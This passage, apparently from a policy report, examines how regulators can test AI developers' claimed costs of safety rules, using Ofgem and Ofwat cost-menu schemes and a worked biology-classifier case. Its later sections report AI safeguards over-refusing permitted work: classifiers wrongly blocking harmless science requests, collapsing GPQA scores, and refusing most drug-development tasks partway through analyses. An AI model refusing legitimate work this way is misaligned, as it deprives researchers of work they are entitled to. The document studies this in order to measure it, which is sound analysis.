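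Haataja and Bryson found in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* that the Commission's own assessment excluded some categories of cost that the study included, and that the Center for Data Innovation had apparently missed the difference. Mueller's total excludes the value of AI projects that companies never start. Bonefeld-Dahl describes a manufacturer that developed a camera to stop animals from triggering its safety barriers at night, but gave up after looking at the Act's requirements. None of the totals would include that loss, though we can't tell from one company's account how common such losses are.

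Nobody appears to have published a measured cost of complying with the AI Act. In March 2026 DIGITALEUROPE was still asking legislators to postpone the deadlines for high-risk systems, so most of the predicted spending wasn't yet due. The closest thing to a measurement is DIGITALEUROPE's survey of 109 members in October 2024, which found their compliance costs had risen by 13 percent in five years. That figure covers all their legal obligations, and the EU passed nearly 40 digital rules in that time.

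### Hours predicted by chatbots

The opposite complaint is that official estimates are too low. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, makes this complaint about new privacy rules in California, which require some businesses to assess the risks of how they use personal data. Economists working for the state talked to people in the industry and estimated 120 hours of work per business in the first year. Rinehart asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer and make their own estimates for these rules, for California's rule on automated decisions, and for a proposed federal rule that would require developers of the most advanced models to report to the government every quarter.

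| First-year hours per business | Official | Claude | Grok | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, risk assessments | 120 | 400 to 580 (Claude and Grok together) | | 90 to 250 |
| California, automated decisions | 240 to 360 | 450 to 640 | 480 to 730 | 80 to 300 |
| Federal reporting rule | 333 | 1,140 | 380 | 280 |

Rinehart concludes that the chatbots "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs". For the first year, that is true of Claude. But Grok's estimate for the federal rule was close to the official figure, and ChatGPT's estimates were below the official figures for that rule and mostly below them for automated decisions. The estimates for later years in California fit Rinehart's conclusion much better. Even ChatGPT expected at least 40 hours of risk assessment a year, while the state expected 18 to 36.

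The main weakness of the method is that Rinehart never tested it on a rule whose actual hours are known. The three chatbots' estimates also aren't independent, because the chatbots were trained on much of the same text, some of which probably comes from consultants and lawyers who sell compliance work. A fair test needs rules whose costs became known only after the chatbots' training ended. Section 404, whose cost the SEC greatly underestimated, may not qualify because the training data could already include its actual cost. Until someone runs such a test, the estimate of 400 to 580 hours is little more than a reason to ask the state how it arrived at 120. Rinehart calls all the estimates "heroic" and treats the chatbots as a gut check.

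The ten-year totals in the article look wrong by a factor of ten. The state expected risk assessments to cost businesses $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year. The most that ten years could cost is therefore

$207 million + 9 × $62 million = $765 million,

but Rinehart gives $4 billion to $7 billion as the total on the state's numbers. The total based on Claude's and Grok's hours, $47 billion to $74 billion, should similarly be about $5 billion to $7 billion. It also assumes that all 52,326 businesses under the privacy law must do risk assessments. The state's $207 million is an average of three scenarios, in which a quarter, half or all of them must. Rinehart has a reasonable objection to that averaging, but part of the gap between the two totals is a difference in coverage and has nothing to do with hours.

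Rinehart has better support for doubting official estimates in general. The article cites the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress and reviewed 200 federal paperwork estimates. The office found that one was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Those errors are a good reason to check official figures, but they go in both directions.

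### One percent of training cost

Two bloggers have had the most specific public argument about what safety rules would cost the companies that train the largest models. Scott Alexander, who supports AI safety rules, estimated that the safety testing under discussion in the US would add about 0.1 percent to the cost of training a model. People at AI companies told Alexander that most of the burden would be complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested 1 percent to include those. Rohit Krishnan replied on the blog Strange Loop Canon that such a figure holds only if a company can keep safety work separate from its other work. Krishnan argued that in practice, coordination between teams slows down the whole organisation.

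Alexander answered that the increase from 0.1 to 1 percent was already meant to cover this friction, so raising the figure again would count the friction twice. Krishnan accepted 1 to 2 percent as a reasonable insider's view of the extra cost, but thought friction worked more like a speed limit than a tax, and so could matter much more.

Alexander is right about the double counting, but Krishnan has found a problem with the unit. The cost of a delay depends on what the company loses each week, which has little to do with what it spent on training. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and each week of delay loses the developer $30 million in profit. One percent of the training cost is $10 million, which would pay for a delay of just over two days. If safety testing holds up the release by a month, the estimate is far too low. Neither writer says how long the delay would be. A regulator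 could ask a developer how long it expects the delay to last, and later compare the answer with its release records.

Alexander's figure is also thinly sourced. It comes from unnamed employees, and he doesn't say how many. They had less reason to exaggerate than a company lobbying against a bill, but people willing to help Alexander may be unusually sympathetic to safety rules.

The Future Society's estimate is in the same range as Alexander's 0.1 percent. For a model like GPT-4, it puts the cost of extra in-house testing, an outside evaluation, documentation and quality management at about €1 million out of €457 million, or 0.22 percent. It covers only work that companies don't already do, and includes nothing for delay. The percentage is also small because the €457 million includes the full price of the chips. If the developer used the same chips for four models and charged a quarter of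 their price to each, the share would rise to about 0.4 percent.

### California's and New York's laws

Three American bills prompted the loudest arguments about how safety rules would affect frontier developers, those with the most advanced models. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and would have put duties on auditors and companies that rent out computing power. The governor vetoed it in September 2024 after strong industry opposition. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, are much lighter and mainly require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, earlier versions of both bills also required outside evaluations, but legislators removed that requirement.

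A prediction about SB 1047 is therefore no guide to the cost of SB 53 or the RAISE Act. How much firms would have spent anyway also matters a great deal, because CSIS finds that the bills that became law largely mirror what the big developers already do. Both laws are also narrow, applying only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In May 2026, CSIS found three such models, from two companies, in public estimates. The true number is probably higher, because developers rarely disclose how much computing they used.

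No developer appears to have published a dollar estimate of what SB 1047, SB 53 or the RAISE Act would cost it. No one has published what complying with SB 53 or the RAISE Act has cost so far, and SB 1047 was vetoed, so it will never have a compliance cost. An assessor who hears that one of these laws is ruinously expensive or nearly free therefore has no public figure to check.

Illinois's recently approved SB 315 requires outside evaluations, which may provide an actual cost to compare with predictions. An evaluator's invoice is much easier to check than friction inside a company. The Future Society predicted that an outside evaluation would cost between about €100,000 and €410,000 per model, depending on the model's size. That prediction was for a different law, but the first invoices from Illinois should at least show whether the range is roughly right.

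## How large a discount to apply and how to keep claims honest

If a regulator has corrected every error it found in a developer's figure and still suspects that the corrected figure is too high, it could apply a discount. Whether the discount would change the decision depends on how far the claim is above the legal limit.

### The break-even ratio

The break-even ratio is the inflation ratio at which a claimed cost, once corrected, no longer justifies refusing the measure:

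break-even ratio = claimed cost ÷ (disproportion factor × benefit).

If the developer has inflated its claim by more than this, it must adopt the safeguard. If it has inflated the claim by less, it may refuse. Here are four claims about a safeguard that would prevent £10 million of harm, with a factor of 3:

| Claimed cost | Break-even ratio | What the regulator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| £24 million | 0.8 | The developer must adopt the safeguard, unless it has understated the cost |
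| £36 million | 1.2 | A modest overstatement decides the case |
| £75 million | 2.5 | Exaggeration on the scale that Hodges found could decide the case |
| £300 million | 10 | The usual overstatement makes no difference |

The regulator should check what a figure covers before calculating the ratio, because even a ratio of 10 does not protect against a basic mistake. Mueller's total for the EU's AI Act, for example, was about 13 times too high on the source study's assumptions, mainly because it counted too many systems.

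The ratio helps the regulator decide when more evidence is worth paying for. Suppose a trial would settle the true cost of a safeguard for £500,000. The developer claims £60 million, a break-even ratio of 2, and the regulator sees an even chance that the true cost is only £20 million. The test multiplies the benefit by 3, bringing it to £30 million, so leaving out a safeguard that costs £20 million counts as a loss of £10 million. An even chance of avoiding that loss is worth £5 million, far more than the trial costs. If the developer claims £300 million instead, the regulator might put the chance that the true cost is £20 million at one in 50. The chance of avoiding the loss is then worth only £200,000, less than the trial costs.

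### Four ways to treat a claim

The simplest option is to accept the developer's figure. This is reasonable if the break-even ratio is very high, or if it is below 1 and the developer has no reason to report too low a figure. For ratios in between, accepting an inflated figure weakens the test.

A regulator could instead cut every claim by the same share, which is quick and treats all developers alike, but nobody knows what the share should be. Most of the twelve predictions Hodges studied were more than double the later cost. Forecasts from Britain's gas and electricity networks, which are monopolies that report to the same regulator every few years, were much closer. Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) compares these companies' forecasts with what they later expected to spend. The forecasts were 1 to 23 percent too high, depending on the group of companies,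 and part of the gap may have been real savings. Harrington and colleagues, who allowed an error of 25 percent, would have counted all of these forecasts as accurate, and halving them would have made them far too low.

A fixed cut also punishes honest firms. Suppose the safeguard would cost £50 million and the developer says so. Halving the claim gives £25 million, which is under the £30 million limit, so the developer has to adopt a safeguard that costs five times the harm it prevents.

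The case for discounting an estimate is weakest when the estimate comes from a government agency. Simpson could not show that agencies' estimates were biased and considered it premature to revise them downwards. That objection gives much less support to a developer resisting a rule, because Simpson did not test industry's predictions.

The regulator could also adjust each estimate according to the type of safeguard and who made the estimate. It might lower a developer's estimate for a rule that sets a maximum rate of successful attacks, but keep or raise an estimate for a rule that requires people to review flagged conversations. This approach uses more of the available evidence and allows for estimates that are too low. But the evidence for each adjustment comes from a handful of cases, and the developer and the regulator could each argue for whichever category suited them.

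The strictest option is to count only costs that the developer has measured, which would give developers a strong reason to measure them. But some real costs, such as customers who never sign up, are very hard to measure, and counting them as zero could force a developer to adopt a safeguard whose costs far exceed its benefits. The rule would also be harder on a small developer that can't afford a large trial.

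A combination works better than any of the four. The regulator accepts the part of the claim that the developer has measured and discounts only the rest. Suppose a £40 million claim includes £22 million of measured costs and £18 million of predicted ones. Halving the whole claim gives £20 million, and the developer must adopt the safeguard. Halving only the predicted part gives £22 million + £9 million = £31 million, and the refusal just stands. The break-even ratio for the predicted part is

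£18 million ÷ (£30 million − £22 million) = 2.25,

compared with 1.33 for the whole claim. So the regulator now needs to believe in a much larger exaggeration before it can reject the refusal.

The regulator must not discount a claim for an error it has already corrected. In the virology example, correcting the developer's $200,000 claim gave the true loss of $50,000. Halving that figure as well would understate the loss at $25,000. Past inflation ratios include errors like the developer's, so a discount based on them is suitable only for uncorrected claims.

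### Gaming

If developers know that a regulator halves every claim, they will double their claims. A developer that wants the regulator to end up with £40 million will say £80 million. When the regulator later notices that claims have become more inflated and divides by four, developers will multiply by four. The figures grow without becoming more informative, and only the developers that keep telling the truth are worse off.

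Keeping the discount secret probably wouldn't help. In *On Imperfect Information and Optimal Pollution Control*, Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1980) considered firms that don't know how the regulator will use their cost reports. They thought such firms might tell the truth for lack of a better plan, but would more likely exaggerate.

A developer can't double every number, though. It can't double an estimate that a classifier will wrongly block 60 percent of virology questions, because the result would exceed 100 percent. It also can't easily double a figure it has already given to investors or customers, or one that an outsider could check next month. The easiest figure to inflate is a single total in pounds that nobody can break down.

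### Kwerel's scheme

Economists have looked for schemes in which a firm does best by telling the truth, so that the regulator needs no discount. Evan Kwerel published the best-known scheme for pollution in 1977. The regulator asks firms what cutting emissions would cost them and uses the answers to decide how many tradable permits to issue. It also promises to pay a fixed subsidy for every permit a firm holds but doesn't use.

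Suppose that with 50 permits issued, one more ton of pollution does £50 of harm, and that this figure rises by £1 with each further permit. If firms report honestly, the regulator learns that at 50 permits, cutting one more ton would also cost £50. It issues 50 permits and sets the subsidy at £50, and permits sell for £50.

If firms exaggerate their costs, the regulator might issue 60 permits and set the subsidy at £60, the harm from one more ton at that level. Without the subsidy, permits would sell for £40, but nobody will sell one for less than the £60 the government pays, so the price is £60. If firms understate their costs, the regulator might issue only 40 permits, with a subsidy of £40. Permits are then scarce, and firms bid the price up to £60. Either lie raises the price from £50 to £60, so firms that have to buy permits do best if the reports are true.

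Dasgupta and colleagues list several limitations of the scheme. It needs many firms competing for permits, and a ton from one firm must do the same harm as a ton from another. A firm also does best by reporting honestly only if it expects the others to be honest. They propose a tax that removes this condition. Each firm pays for the total damage plus the costs that all the other firms report, with an adjustment that its own report can't affect. The firm's own costs plus its tax then rise and fall with the total cost to society, so the firm does best when that total is as low as possible and gains nothing by misleading the regulator. Montero's *Simple Auction Mechanism for Optimal Allocation of the Commons* (2006) describes Kwerel's scheme as quite simple but limited, whether the regulator sells the permits or gives them away. Montero saw no sign of regulators using the more complicated alternatives.

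None of this fits the most advanced AI very well. Only a few developers build it, a dangerous answer about viruses isn't interchangeable with one about hacking, and nobody knows how much harm one more dangerous answer would do.

For a single safeguard, a fee would be simpler. In the earlier example, the regulator could charge £30 million for permission to leave out the safeguard. A developer that would lose £20 million by adopting the safeguard would then adopt it, and one that would lose £40 million would pay the fee. Neither would have to make a claim about its losses. But developers would compare the fee with their own losses, not their users', and few governments would sell permission to run a catastrophic risk.

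### Menus of contracts

British utility regulators have tried to reward honest forecasts. Energy networks and water companies are monopolies, so a regulator limits what they can charge by deciding how much they should need to spend. The companies know their costs better than the regulator and gain from a high estimate. From 2005, Ofgem offered energy networks a menu of contracts, and Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, later did the same for water companies.

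A company chooses its contract by submitting a forecast. The forecast determines the company's spending allowance, the share it keeps of any saving (and bears of any overspend), and an extra payment or charge. Its reward is

share × (allowance − actual spending) + extra payment.

The table shows part of a menu that Ofwat proposed, taken from *Menu regulation* (2008), an article by the economics consultancy Oxera. All amounts are percentages of the regulator's own cost estimate.

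| | Forecast of 90 | Forecast of 100 | Forecast of 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's share | 35% | 30% | 25% |
| Allowance | 97.5 | 100 | 102.5 |
| Extra payment | 0.62 | 0 | −0.88 |
| Reward if it spends 90 | 3.25 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| Reward if it spends 100 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Reward if it spends 110 | −3.75 | −3.00 | −2.75 |

In each of the last three rows, the company does best if its forecast equals its spending. A company that expects to spend 90 earns 3.25 if it forecasts 90 and 2.25 if it forecasts 110. A company that needs to spend 110 loses money with every contract, but it loses least if it forecasts 110. Whatever a company has forecast, it earns more by spending less.

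Small exaggerations cost very little, however. In this menu, the reward that a company gives up by forecasting wrongly is

0.0025 × (forecast − actual spending)².

A company that overstates by 10 therefore loses 0.25, and one that overstates by 20 loses 1. Now suppose a company that needs 100 forecasts 110, and this persuades the regulator to raise its own estimate from 100 to 101. The company gains about 0.30 from the higher estimate and loses about 0.25 for the bad forecast, so it gains overall by lying, even though the regulator's estimate rose by only 1 percent.

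### What became of the menus

Ofgem gave up menus for roughly this reason. Its *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2019) explained that a menu works only if the regulator's view of costs is independent of the companies' view, and that for gas networks and electricity transmission it wasn't. Ofgem also called the menu complex and often misunderstood. Companies had forecast more than they spent throughout the period, and Ofgem concluded that the menu had not given them a strong enough reason to forecast accurately. In one menu, a company that forecast £105 million and spent £85 million would have earned £12.1 million, only £0.3 million less than if it had forecast accurately.

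The water companies' menu gave them even less incentive to predict accurately. Anglian Water's *Future use of menus as part of price setting methodology* (2015) reviewed companies' 2014 choices. A company that saved 10 percent earned 5.00 if it had left its choice at 100 and 5.10 if it had predicted the saving. Companies left 20 of 26 choices unchanged. They also chose after Ofwat had published its final estimates, so an honest answer could no longer improve those estimates. Anglian was subject to these rules and wanted Ofwat to drop menus, but other companies seem to have shared its view. Of the 12 that answered its survey, 11 rated the importance of the menu choice at 1 or 2 out of 5.

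The same companies cared much more about a simpler incentive. Ofwat graded their business plans and promised better treatment for the companies with the best ones. Ten of the 12 rated this incentive 4 or 5, although Ofwat had not said in advance how large the rewards would be. One employee said of a competition, "my chief exec is going to want to win it". Public comparison might have a similar effect on AI developers, who already compete over test scores.

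Regulators can also undermine a menu by changing it after companies submit their plans. Ofgem did this with local electricity networks. A company was originally due neither reward nor penalty if its forecast matched Ofgem's estimate, but Ofgem raised that break-even point to 102.9 percent of the estimate, a change worth £290 million to the companies. *British Gas Trading Limited*, a document from the energy supplier's 2015 appeal, describes the dispute. British Gas argued that the change rewarded companies for poor information. Ofgem replied that it had also cut about £750 million from the companies' allowances after seeing their plans. Without the change, none of the companies still under the menu would have earned a reward, and Ofgem feared that this would make them less open next time.

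Ofwat replaced its menu with a simpler table for the 2019 price review. A company that asked for 10 percent more than Ofwat's estimate would keep 40 percent of any saving and bear 60 percent of any overspend, instead of half of each. When some companies appealed against that review, Ofwat denied in its *Reference of the PR19 final determinations* (2020) that the table had pushed companies to ask for too little.

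From 2021, Ofgem's replacement let a company keep 50 percent of any saving on costs that Ofgem could estimate independently, but only 15 percent on the rest. A company therefore gained much less by inflating a cost that Ofgem couldn't check. In practice, Ofgem combined the two rates into a single average for each company. If Ofgem removed a poorly justified cost from a plan, it also charged the company 10 percent of the amount. It kept the charge low because the company had already lost the allowance, and a larger charge might have punished it twice. Some companies objected that managers can save the most on uncertain costs, so a low share there discourages the most useful effort.

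According to Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2024), the new scheme rewarded five of eight companies, gave two nothing, and charged National Grid's electricity transmission business £64.1 million, or 1.19 percent of its allowed spending. Some companies asked for the old menu back, but Ofgem kept a revised version of the new scheme. In the next round, the results ranged from a penalty to a reward of 11.8 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of return on equity, out of a maximum of 60, according to Oxera's *Depiction of RIIO-3 Final Determinations*. These figures can't show whether the companies' forecasts became more honest.

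An AI regulator doesn't set developers' revenues, so it couldn't copy these contracts directly, but it could follow Ofgem in giving more weight to costs it can check.

### Who has to prove the cost

A regulator that puts the burden of proof on the developer may not need to discount the developer's claims. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 already puts that burden on employers. Under section 40, an accused employer has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. If the evidence leaves the cost uncertain, the employer hasn't proved it. An AI developer under the same rule would have a reason to measure lost helpfulness carefully, and would gain nothing by doubling a figure it couldn't support.

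HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, also doesn't let a firm justify leaving out a measure by cost-benefit analysis alone, or use such an analysis to undermine established good practice. Under the same rule, if most AI developers already screened requests for help with biological weapons, one of them couldn't drop its screening just by producing a high cost estimate.

The regulator has to say in advance what counts as proof. Ofgem listed this evidence: the company's past spending, the results of a competitive tender, comparisons with other firms or countries, and unit costs where it could adjust for the number of units. An AI developer could provide close equivalents, such as the false positive rate of its last classifier, quotes from outside evaluators, rivals' results on the same test, and the computing cost of each screened request.

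Putting the burden of proof on developers can still lead to wrong decisions. If a safeguard would make a model much less helpful but the developer can't prove it, the developer will have to adopt a safeguard it would have been right to refuse. This is more likely with a new kind of safeguard, which is a reason to let the developer prove its case with a small trial.

The UK Treasury's Green Book, the government's guide to judging public spending, tells departments to raise, rather than discount, the cost estimates for their own projects because such estimates are usually too low. This adjustment for "optimism bias" shrinks as the evidence improves. For ordinary civil engineering, such as a new road, departments traditionally start by adding 44 percent to the capital cost. They can reduce the addition to as little as 3 percent as they show that they have dealt with the causes of past overruns.

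The Treasury's rule is consistent with discounting firms' claims, because a department that wants a road benefits from a low cost estimate, while a firm resisting a rule benefits from a high one. An AI regulator could start by discounting the helpfulness losses predicted by a developer that opposes a rule, then reduce the discount as the developer supplies measurements. The regulator could start with an uplift instead when a developer says its preferred safeguard will barely reduce helpfulness.

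### Trials and outside testers

A developer can measure much of the helpfulness lost to a classifier without blocking anyone. The developer runs the proposed classifier in the background on live traffic and records what it would have blocked, while the existing safeguards still control what users see. Experts then judge a random sample of the flagged requests. If 50 out of 10,000 random requests are false positives, the rate is 0.5 percent, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.14 percentage points. A sample that size might contain only 100 virology questions, so the developer should sample the affected fields separately.

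A background test can't show whether blocked users would rephrase, go elsewhere or give up. To find that out, the developer has to give some randomly chosen users the new classifier and leave the others on the current one. No one gets less protection than before, and the comparison uses HSE's usual baseline, the current situation.

The developer shouldn't control the whole trial, because it can make almost any classifier look bad by setting the cutoff too low. The regulator should ask how many harmless requests the classifier would block, and how many attacks it would stop, at each of several cutoffs. The regulator should also set the trial's length and main measure beforehand, so the developer can't choose the worst week afterwards.

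Independent testers could check these results, but they need better access than most have had. The most useful test compares the same model with and without the disputed safeguard, as with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Testers also need to use prompts the developer hasn't seen and publish what they find. Some testers didn't run their private questions on Fable 5 because of Anthropic's data policy, so an agreement to delete the prompts afterwards would help. Real users' requests are more sensitive, so testers could examine a sample on the developer's own computers, with names removed.

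Testers with access to several models could also compare developers. Ofgem sets a smaller maximum penalty for costs it can compare across companies, because a company has less power to raise its own allowance when others do the same work for less. If two developers stop about the same share of attacks, but one wrongly blocks 3 percent of harmless biology requests and the other 30 percent, the second can't easily argue that its rate is unavoidable.

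### Exemptions that expire

Developers are sometimes right that a safeguard would reduce helpfulness too much today, so a regulator can grant an exemption that ends on a fixed date unless the developer proves its case again. This limits the damage if the claim is false, and gives engineers time to find a method that reduces helpfulness less if it is true.

The EU sets time limits on exemptions from its ban on lead and other hazardous substances in electronics. For most products, an exemption lasts at most five years, and a firm must apply for renewal at least 18 months before it ends. But the exemption stays in force until the European Commission decides on the application, so a slow decision helps the firm. An AI regulator should let an exemption expire on schedule even if it hasn't finished its review, as long as the developer has had a fair chance to submit evidence.

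Five years would be far too long for AI. Anthropic replaced its first biology classifier for Fable 5 in just over eight weeks, so a review after three to six months would be more suitable. For some safeguards, it is better to apply the rule first and loosen it later, because a biologist can usually recover from losing access to a model for three months, but the victims of a serious attack can't. If the possible harm is mild or easy to reverse, the exemption can come first.

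If an exempted developer never adopts the safeguard, there will be no evidence of whether it exaggerated the loss of helpfulness. As a condition of the exemption, the regulator should therefore require a trial in which the developer runs the safeguard on a small share of traffic, or in the background, and reports the results before the review.

A later comparison is fair only if the developer states its prediction precisely at the start. The prediction should include the model version, the cutoff, the group of users, the period, a best guess, and a range. Someone can check a prediction such as "between 5 and 15 percent of harmless virology requests in the first three months." If the model or the attacks change in the meantime, the developer should be able to explain a miss.

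After comparing several of a developer's predictions with actual costs, the regulator can use that record instead of a general discount. It should divide each actual cost by the predicted cost and average the results, since average inflation ratios are misleading. If a developer's actual costs came to 50, 70 and 90 percent of its last three predictions, the average is 70 percent, and the regulator might reduce the next £40 million claim to £28 million. Three results are limited evidence for a correction, but it is at least specific to the developer, and an honest developer can remove it by predicting accurately. The regulator could also publish the predictions next to the outcomes. Fines are riskier, since a developer that expects one for every wrong prediction will give ranges too wide to be useful. They are better reserved for developers that hide data or make claims that contradict their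 own records.

### Waiting until AI can do the work

A rule could also take effect only once it is cheap to comply with. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, propose this for work that AI systems will soon be able to do, such as testing other models, watching for security incidents and writing reports. The two authors generally disagree about how strictly governments should regulate AI, but both think automation could narrow the dispute.

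Their example is a law requiring permission to export certain models that could help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. Checking whether a model is that dangerous currently takes a lot of work by human experts, which a small company might not be able to afford. The law would therefore take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test existed. The test would have to be wrong no more than 1 percent of the time in either direction, cost no more than $10,000 per model, be available to every affected company on fair terms, and produce a summary that people could check. All these numbers are placeholders.

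Under this approach, nobody has to believe a developer's forecast of what the testing will cost, because the law takes effect only once the test's actual price is low enough. This also gives companies that want to sell such a test a reason to develop one.

O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the dangerous ability may arrive before the cheap test, in which case the law would start too late. Some costs will also remain however good AI becomes. AI agents can't physically guard a data centre or shorten a required six-month wait before a model's release, and some testing needs people. A developer that dislikes the law also has a reason not to help build the test that would bring it into force, so governments may need to pay someone else to build the test.

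The proposal covers the cost of compliance work, which is separate from lost helpfulness, but a regulator could write a similar condition for a classifier. The rule would take effect once an available classifier stopped a set share of attacks while wrongly blocking no more than, say, 2 percent of harmless requests in the most affected field. Anthropic's first prototype, which refused 44 percent of all traffic, would have clearly failed that condition. Its successor refused under 2 percent of traffic overall but could still have failed in chemistry or biology, where most false positives would be.

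## A worked assessment of one developer's claim

This case follows one claim from the developer's first figure to a regulator's order. The developer and its money figures are fictional, but three percentages come from Anthropic's real safeguards: the 23.7 percent that its 2025 classifiers added to computing costs, the roughly 1 percent that a later design added, and the 85 percent cut in Fable 5's biology fallbacks.

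A regulator wants the developer to put a biology classifier on its most capable model, which has none. The developer replies that this would cost $437 million a year:

computing: 23.7 percent × $1 billion = $237 million

lost use: 4 percent × $5 billion = $200 million.

The developer spends $1 billion a year on running the model and has yearly revenue of $5 billion. It expects the classifier to block a request in 4 percent of sessions and counts each of those sessions as a total loss.

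The regulator estimates that the classifier would lower the yearly chance of an attack doing $100 billion of harm by 0.06 percentage points, say from 0.10 to 0.04 percent. That reduction is worth 0.0006 × $100 billion = $60 million a year. With a disproportion factor of 3, the developer would have to accept a yearly cost of up to $180 million. Its claimed cost is higher, so if the claim is taken at face value, the developer may refuse to add the classifier.

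The break-even ratio is 437 ÷ 180, or about 2.4, so the claim would have to be too high by more than that factor to change the outcome. There may be a four in five chance that the claim is too high, but a general suspicion of industry figures doesn't show that it is too high by that much. Halving it would leave $218.5 million, and the refusal would stand. HSE's rule about uncertain inputs would let an inspector send the claim back, since 2.4 is less than 3, but the regulator would still need a better figure.

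### Computing

The developer's 23.7 percent figure is for Anthropic's 2025 design. The later design, which gives most requests only a cheap check, would add 1 percent to the bill, or $10 million instead of $237 million. The total would then fall to $210 million, which is still over the limit.

Anthropic's 1 percent figure was for an expensive model, so the share could be higher here. The developer can measure its own share by running the new design in the background, as Cunningham and colleagues did for a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic.

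### Blocked sessions

The developer assumed that a blocked session is worth nothing. Suppose it instead sends those sessions to an older model, which keeps half their value. The loss is then $100 million, the total is $110 million, and the developer must adopt the safeguard.

The figure of one half is a guess, and the published evidence only loosely supports it. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it handled alone. Where its safeguards diverted work to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6 percent, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. If the two sets of tasks were equally hard, the fallback kept about three quarters of the value. It may keep less for research. In a blind comparison of molecular biology hypotheses, Anthropic's scientists preferred those from Mythos 5 to those from Opus models about 80 percent of the time.

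Fortunately the guess doesn't have to be accurate. If the fallback keeps a share s of the value, the developer must adopt the safeguard whenever

$10 million + $200 million × (1 − s) ≤ $180 million,

which holds if s is at least 15 percent. The developer would have to show that the older model is nearly useless to the people it diverts.

### Tuning

A more precise classifier would reduce the loss further. If the developer could cut wrong blocks by 85 percent, as Anthropic did, lost use would fall from $100 million to $15 million and the total to $25 million. (This treats every blocked session as harmless, which is nearly true because attackers are so rare.)

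The 85 percent is a measurement of Anthropic's classifier but only a forecast for this developer, which hasn't built one yet. Tuning could also let more attacks through, and the $60 million estimate of the benefit would then be too high.

Some evidence suggests that large gains in precision are possible with little loss of protection. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening genetic designs, reports how often three Claude models refused to engage with toxin sequences and with harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83 percent of the toxins and 38 percent of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76 percent of the toxins but only 7 percent of the harmless sequences. The difference on toxins could be due to chance, but the difference on harmless sequences is too large for that. However, these are two different models, so the comparison can't show what happens when a developer retunes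 one classifier.

### The users hidden by the average

Every correction so far has lowered the figure, but the regulator also has to look for costs the developer left out. The 4 percent average probably omits one, because it is based on what the average session earns, and a professional biologist may lose much more than that when a session is blocked.

Tests of Fable 5 show that an average can hide such a loss. The testing company Vals AI scored the model twice, once with the fallback's answers included and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall index only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent, but it lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18 to 55.56 percent. The share of affected work also depends on who uses the model. Anthropic reported fallbacks in less than 5 percent of sessions, while Artificial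 Analysis (2026), another testing company, recorded them in about 8 percent of its tasks, mostly science questions.

Tuning may not help these users. LatchBio tested Fable 5.1 in September, after the 85 percent cut, and the model answered only 7 of 100 tasks on one of LatchBio's drug-development benchmarks. It also refused every long task in the company's collection. Many refusals came partway through an analysis, typically after the model had run four commands, so a researcher would lose the work already done as well as the answer.

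Suppose 20,000 professional biologists each lose $5,000 worth of work a year beyond the value already counted. This adds $100 million to the cost of each version of the classifier, bringing the total to $210 million for the untuned version and $125 million for the tuned one. The developer may refuse the untuned version but must adopt the tuned one.

| Version of the figure | Computing | Lost use | Specialists | Total | Can the developer refuse? |
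|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim as made | $237 million | $200 million | not counted | $437 million | Yes |
| Cheaper design | $10 million | $200 million | not counted | $210 million | Yes |
| Cheaper design with fallback | $10 million | $100 million | not counted | $110 million | No |
| The same, tuned | $10 million | $15 million | not counted | $25 million | No |
| Untuned, specialists included | $10 million | $100 million | $100 million | $210 million | Yes |
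| Tuned, specialists included | $10 million | $15 million | $100 million | $125 million | No |

HSE might not accept the specialists' $100 million, because its checklist counts only costs that the duty holder incurs. On a strict reading, the biologists' losses would matter only if they cancelled their subscriptions, and the developer might have to adopt even the untuned version. The regulator in this case does count users' losses. Otherwise it could require a safeguard that made the model useless to biologists, as long as they kept their subscriptions. The regulator should announce this choice before asking for figures, because it determines whether the developer has to adopt the untuned version.

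The developer also left out the cost of building and tuning the classifier. With the specialists included, the tuned version is $55 million a year below the limit, so these costs would change the result only if they exceeded that amount.

### Measurements and discounts

The computing correction is based on measured overhead. Anthropic built the lower-overhead design and reported the figure, which this developer can check on its own servers. The regulator halved the value of blocked sessions as a discount, without knowing the right amount. The computing correction removed $227 million and the discount only $100 million, but the total first fell below the limit when the discount was applied.

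The regulator can replace that discount with a measurement by having experts grade both models' answers blind. The $100 million figure for specialists is also a guess, this time adjusted upwards, and a survey of biologists who use the model would improve it. The developer could refuse the tuned version only if that figure rose above $155 million.

### The benefit

The $60 million benefit is the least certain number in the case. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's guidance for inspectors of major industrial hazards, warns that estimates of how often an accident will happen may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the true benefit were $6 million, the limit would be $18 million, and the developer could refuse even the $25 million version. If it were $600 million, the limit would be $1.8 billion, and the developer would have to adopt the safeguard even at the $437 million it first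 claimed.

Published forecasts suggest that $60 million may be much too low. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) considered future AI systems that could coach people through making a virus and planning an attack. Righetti estimated that, without safeguards, such systems would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. The extra harm would average about $100 billion a year. A classifier that prevented 1 percent of that harm would be worth $1 billion a year, more than twice the developer's original claim.

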